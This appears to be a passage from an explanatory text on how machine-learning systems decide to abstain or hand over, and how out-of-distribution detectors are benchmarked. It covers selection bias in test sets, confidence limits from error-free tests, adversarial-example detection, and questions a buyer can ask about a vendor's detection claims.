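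These rewards teach a model to detect faulty questions, but not to admit that it can't solve a sound one. Suppose a model has no chance of solving a problem, and there is a 30% chance that the problem is faulty. Attempting it scores 0 on average. Refusing, with the right explanation if there is a fault, scores an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so the model does better to guess. Refusing scores better only if the chance of a fault is above 50%. To teach both kinds of abstention, a builder would also have to make a refusal score more than a wrong answer on sound problems.

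### Learning when to hand over

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. To label each problem, they had the model attempt it five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were.

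This training has a complication that the digit reader's threshold doesn't. The same network makes the decision and solves the problem, so training it to decide can change what it can solve, and the labels become out of date. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model's solving ability again after training. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, they found:

| Training | Quality of decisions | Solving ability kept |
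|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Imitating the labels | 0.41 | 13% |
| Imitating explanations and labels | 0.65 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

The quality measure is macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two decisions, so a model can't score well by always attempting the problem. Training the model to imitate bare labels almost destroyed its ability to solve problems, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct decisions, left that ability intact.

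The decisions also took little computation. On the same problems, semantic entropy with five full answers scored 0.75, and checking how often five answers agreed scored 0.78. The trained model did slightly better using about 150 tokens, without attempting a solution.

Reinforcement learning had less of an advantage in larger models and on science questions. For Qwen3-14B on science, it scored 0.57, below the 0.61 from imitating explanations. A builder who doesn't want to change the solver, and so risk harming it, can train a separate small network to read its internal activity. In a related comparison on mathematics, such a network scored about 0.7 and reinforcement learning about 0.85.

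## Testing a system against unknowns nobody can list

Any test of whether a system detects unknown inputs uses a finite set of them, such as letters for a system that reads digits or invented terms for a language model. The result applies to that set, and how far it applies to other unknown inputs depends mostly on who chose the test inputs and how.

### The standard design

Researchers usually treat one dataset as known and several others as unknown. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a network on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and test it on 9,000 more. Their near unknowns are photographs of other objects from two similar collections. Their far unknowns are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They compute AUROC and FPR95 for each collection, then average them within each group.

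In the first version of the benchmark, Yang and colleagues defined near unknowns as differing from the known images only in meaning, and far unknowns as differing in style too. Far unknowns are easier to detect because a detector can rely on the change of style without recognising that the object is new. Researchers in open-set recognition avoid this problem by holding out some classes of a single dataset, a method Salehi and colleagues describe. A researcher might, for example, train a digit reader on 0 to 5 and then show it 6 to 9. But this leaves few known and few unknown classes, which makes the test less like real use.

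The line between near and far is partly arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues could not group ImageNet's unknowns by meaning because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so they grouped them by how hard they were to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead sorts unknowns into three groups by their distance from the known dataset in CLIP's feature space. Images of house numbers fell in the middle group when the known dataset was CIFAR-10 and in the far group when it was TinyImageNet.

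Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods, and none was best everywhere. These are the AUROCs of four of them:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

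ASH removes and rescales some of the network's internal activations before computing a score. It was the best of the four methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The networks tested on the two datasets also differed in size, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

### How much the choice of unknowns matters

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, applied 21 detectors to one accurate ImageNet network, EVA02-L. For each collection of unknown images, they reported the lowest FPR95 that any of the 21 achieved:

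| Unknown images | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier collection | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, their own collection | 65.0% |

A builder could truthfully claim that this network misses about 1% of unknown images or 65%, depending on the collection used to test it. Both figures are biased low because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results.

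Their own collection consists of labelling mistakes in ImageNet's validation set. One image shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among the 1,000 classes, but ImageNet originally labelled it "electric ray". The way these objects were selected makes them hard, since people had already mistaken them for known classes. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, and the network may have learned from some of them that such fish are rays. That would make this test harder than one with a species that never appeared in training.

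Confirming that an image is unknown is also hard. The researchers started with 2,597 images that earlier reviewers had not assigned to any ImageNet class. They confirmed only 655 as unknown, found a known object in 962 and could not settle the other 980. If 10% of the "unknown" images in a test actually show known classes, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of known images will appear to wrongly accept about 9.5% of the unknown ones, a measure called FPR95.

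Another of their experiments shows how much it helps to know what is in the test. They used eight networks that match images with text and compared each image with the class names and a list of negative labels. The average FPR95 was 74.6% with labels from a general dictionary, 58.6% with labels that a language model suggested as similar to each known class, and 13.8% with the correct names of the test's unknown objects. The networks could distinguish most of the objects when given the right names, but a builder would have those names only after seeing the test.

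### Tuning on the test

Many detectors have settings to adjust, such as the number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues report that several earlier papers chose these settings using the same unknown images as the final test. In the first version of their own benchmark, some classes also appeared in both the training outliers and the test. For those classes, detection became ordinary classification, because the network had already been trained on the supposed unknowns.

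Their remedy is to use different classes of unknown images for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. This is a clear improvement, but some hints about the test remain. For ImageNet, the images for choosing settings come from the same collection as one of the far test sets, so they share its style.

The detector that scores best on a test set can look better than it is, even when none of the detectors has learned from that set. Suppose 21 detectors each miss 20% of unknown images, and their mistakes are independent. On a test with 100 unknown images, the luckiest detector will typically miss only about 12. A builder who reports that result understates the miss rate by about eight percentage points, and would need new test images to discover the error.

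### Unusual inputs that belong to the task

Suppose a digit reader refuses 5% of clear digits, 60% of blurred digits and 70% of letters. A blurred digit is still a digit, so refusing it is a false alarm. If the test contains only clear digits and letters, the false-alarm rate is 5%. If half the digits are blurred, the rate is 32.5%. If the test counts blurred digits as unknown, those refusals count as successes.

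Zhang and colleagues include a "full-spectrum" test that counts photographs with blur, noise or a changed style as known if they show a known class. All the methods they tried performed significantly worse on this test. Jaziri and colleagues found that common detectors separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images well from altered ones and from new classes such as butterflies, but gave overlapping scores to the different kinds of unusual image. A builder needs to tell these kinds apart because a noisy image may need cleaning, while a new class may call for retraining.

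Tests can also mix up unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the network misreads. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, separated the two. They trained no new networks but collected 56 versions of one design, ResNet-50, that differed in how their makers had trained them on ImageNet. Three of their 21 detectors had these AUROCs:

| Method | Unknown images against correctly read known ones | Unknown images against misread known ones | Misread known images against correctly read ones |
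|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM looks for unusual statistics in the features at several layers of the network. It distinguished unknown images from known ones equally well whether or not the network had classified the known ones correctly, but it was useless for finding the network's mistakes. Softmax confidence was much better at that. A test that penalises a detector for refusing misclassified digits is wrong for a bank that wants to avoid wrong answers of any kind, because the bank would want those digits refused.

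### Rankings that change with the network

A detector's rank also depends on the network it is used with. SCALE, another method that adjusts activations, did best on average across the 56 networks, but its average rank was only 5.15 out of 21. The kind of unknown image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Many detectors did best or nearly best on the network with standard training, probably the one their inventors used to develop them.

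Krumpl and colleagues also found that a network's accuracy is a poor predictor of its detection performance. Average detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the standard network's accuracy, then declined slightly among networks with more elaborate training. Most of the networks below 76% had been trained against attacks, which may partly explain the rise.

GRAM came second in this comparison, with an average rank of 6.54. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it was near the bottom on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.62 on near unknowns and 0.80 on far ones. Krumpl and colleagues also tested on digits, clothing and synthetic patterns, which may explain part of the difference.

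Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. On the convolutional network, scores based on the logits did best against unknowns that resembled the known images, while scores based on distances and class boundaries did better as the resemblance decreased. On the transformer, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features a compressed description failed to reproduce. The transformer had extensive pre-training and the convolutional network had none, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

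They also tried to predict, from the geometry of a network's features on its training data, which scores would suit it. For each network, their method listed about eight of the 22 scores without using any unknown images. For near unknowns, the best score on the list fell short of the best overall by 0.93 points on their error measure, compared with 2.08 points for the strongest single choice. A random list of the same length fell short by 1.46, so about half of the gain came from having eight tries. The builder would still need unknown images to find out which of the eight was best. On 47 ImageNet networks, random lists did about as well as the predicted ones.

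### What a perfect test result can show

Suppose a digit reader refuses all 300 unknown images in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If the system misses none of 300 test images, the builder can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 1%. With n images and no misses, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

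Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, points out that the number of labelled failure examples needed grows in proportion to the possible loss. If accepting an unknown image costs £1,000 and the builder wants an average loss below £1 per unknown image, the miss rate has to be below 0.1%. If it costs £10,000, the miss rate has to be below 0.01%, and showing this takes about 30,000 test images without a miss. Qian adds that a well-run system stops producing labelled failures because it refers the dangerous cases to someone else.

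The calculation assumes that the images are independent. If the 300 images show 30 kinds of object, ten of each, and the reader treats all images of one kind alike, the test has only 30 independent results. The limit on the chance of missing a new kind then rises from 1% to about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the builder fixed the threshold before the test. If the reader missed four images and the builder tightened the threshold until it caught them, the 300 images no longer support the 1% limit.

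The limit applies only to unknown images drawn in the same way as the test images. If a share w of the unknown images in use belongs to kinds that the test left out, the reader might miss all of those, and the limit becomes

1% × (1 − w) + w.

With w at 6%, this is about 7%. Testing more images of the same kinds would barely lower it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the two sources of error by repeatedly drawing 655 images from each of the larger test collections. The FPR95 typically varied by less than two percentage points between samples from the same collection, but the spread between collections was 13 to 16 points.

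The builder can reduce this problem by drawing test images at random from actual use, but if 1% of the images are unknown, finding 300 of them means checking about 30,000.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these limits applies to an attacker, who can search for a rare image that gets through and submit it repeatedly.

Much of the research on attackers concerns adversarial examples, ordinary inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Classifying these correctly is hard, so many researchers tried to build systems that would only detect and refuse them. Tramèr explains in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that most of the detectors he reviewed had been tested only against fixed attacks, which did not take the detector into account. Many of these detectors failed completely when researchers later tested them against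 adaptive attackers, who tailored their attacks to the detector.

Tramèr also proved that detection is not much easier than classification. Suppose a detector reads an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either reads it correctly or refuses it. Anyone could then build a classifier that never refuses and withstands alterations up to ε/2:

1. Give the altered image to the detector. If it returns an answer, use that answer.
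2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be right. Error-correcting codes use the same idea. If someone sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

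Tramèr used the result to check published claims. For each detector, he compared its claimed accuracy at ε with that of the best available classifier at ε/2. These are the claims for handwritten digits, with grey levels from 0 to 1:

| Largest alteration (ε) | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in each pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| 4.2 in total distance | at least 99% | 72% |
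| 8.9 in total distance | at least 74% | 0% |

The last claim can't be right, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an "altered" 1 could be a real 7. Across three image datasets, 12 of the 14 detection methods he reviewed implied a classifier far better than any that existed at the time, though none of the papers had claimed such an advance.

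The classifier in the proof exists in principle, but nobody could use it, because searching every image within ε/2 would take far too much computation for a neural network. A practical detector might therefore be possible even where a practical classifier is not. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data, and that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation. This argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a surprisingly strong claim about a detector, but it does not prove the claim false.

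Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a given size will succeed, so their results don't depend on how hard anyone tried to break them. The proven figures are much lower than the claims above. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector in Tramèr's comparison handled 37% of images when each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. A certified classifier handled a similar share, 39%, when each pixel could change by up to 4 steps, so the factor of two between detectors and classifiers appeared here as well.

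These certificates cover small changes to images from the known classes. They don't cover images of other things, such as a letter or a shoe, or changes larger than the stated limit. Meinke and Hein's guarantee covers some unknown images, but only those close to particular noise images. Neither kind of certificate bounds the miss rate over everything an attacker could submit.

### Questions to ask about a claim

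Suppose a company says that its digit reader detects 99% of unknown inputs. A buyer could ask:

- Which unknown inputs did the test include? The company should give separate results for letters, smudges and shoes, since an average can hide a failure on one of them. It should also explain whether blurred digits counted as known, and how many independent examples there were of each kind.
- Who chose them, and when? The strongest evidence comes from inputs that someone outside the company chose after it had fixed the network, the score and the threshold.
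- What was the false-alarm rate? A reader that refuses everything detects 100% of unknown inputs. The company should measure false alarms on the buyer's own forms and scanner.
- What share of inputs will be unknown in use? If it is one in 1,000 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, about 98% of refusals will be mistakes, even with 99% detection.
- Did anyone test it against an attacker who knew how the detector worked? If not, the 99% applies only where nobody is trying to get past it. If the company has a certificate, the buyer should check which inputs and what size of alteration it covers.
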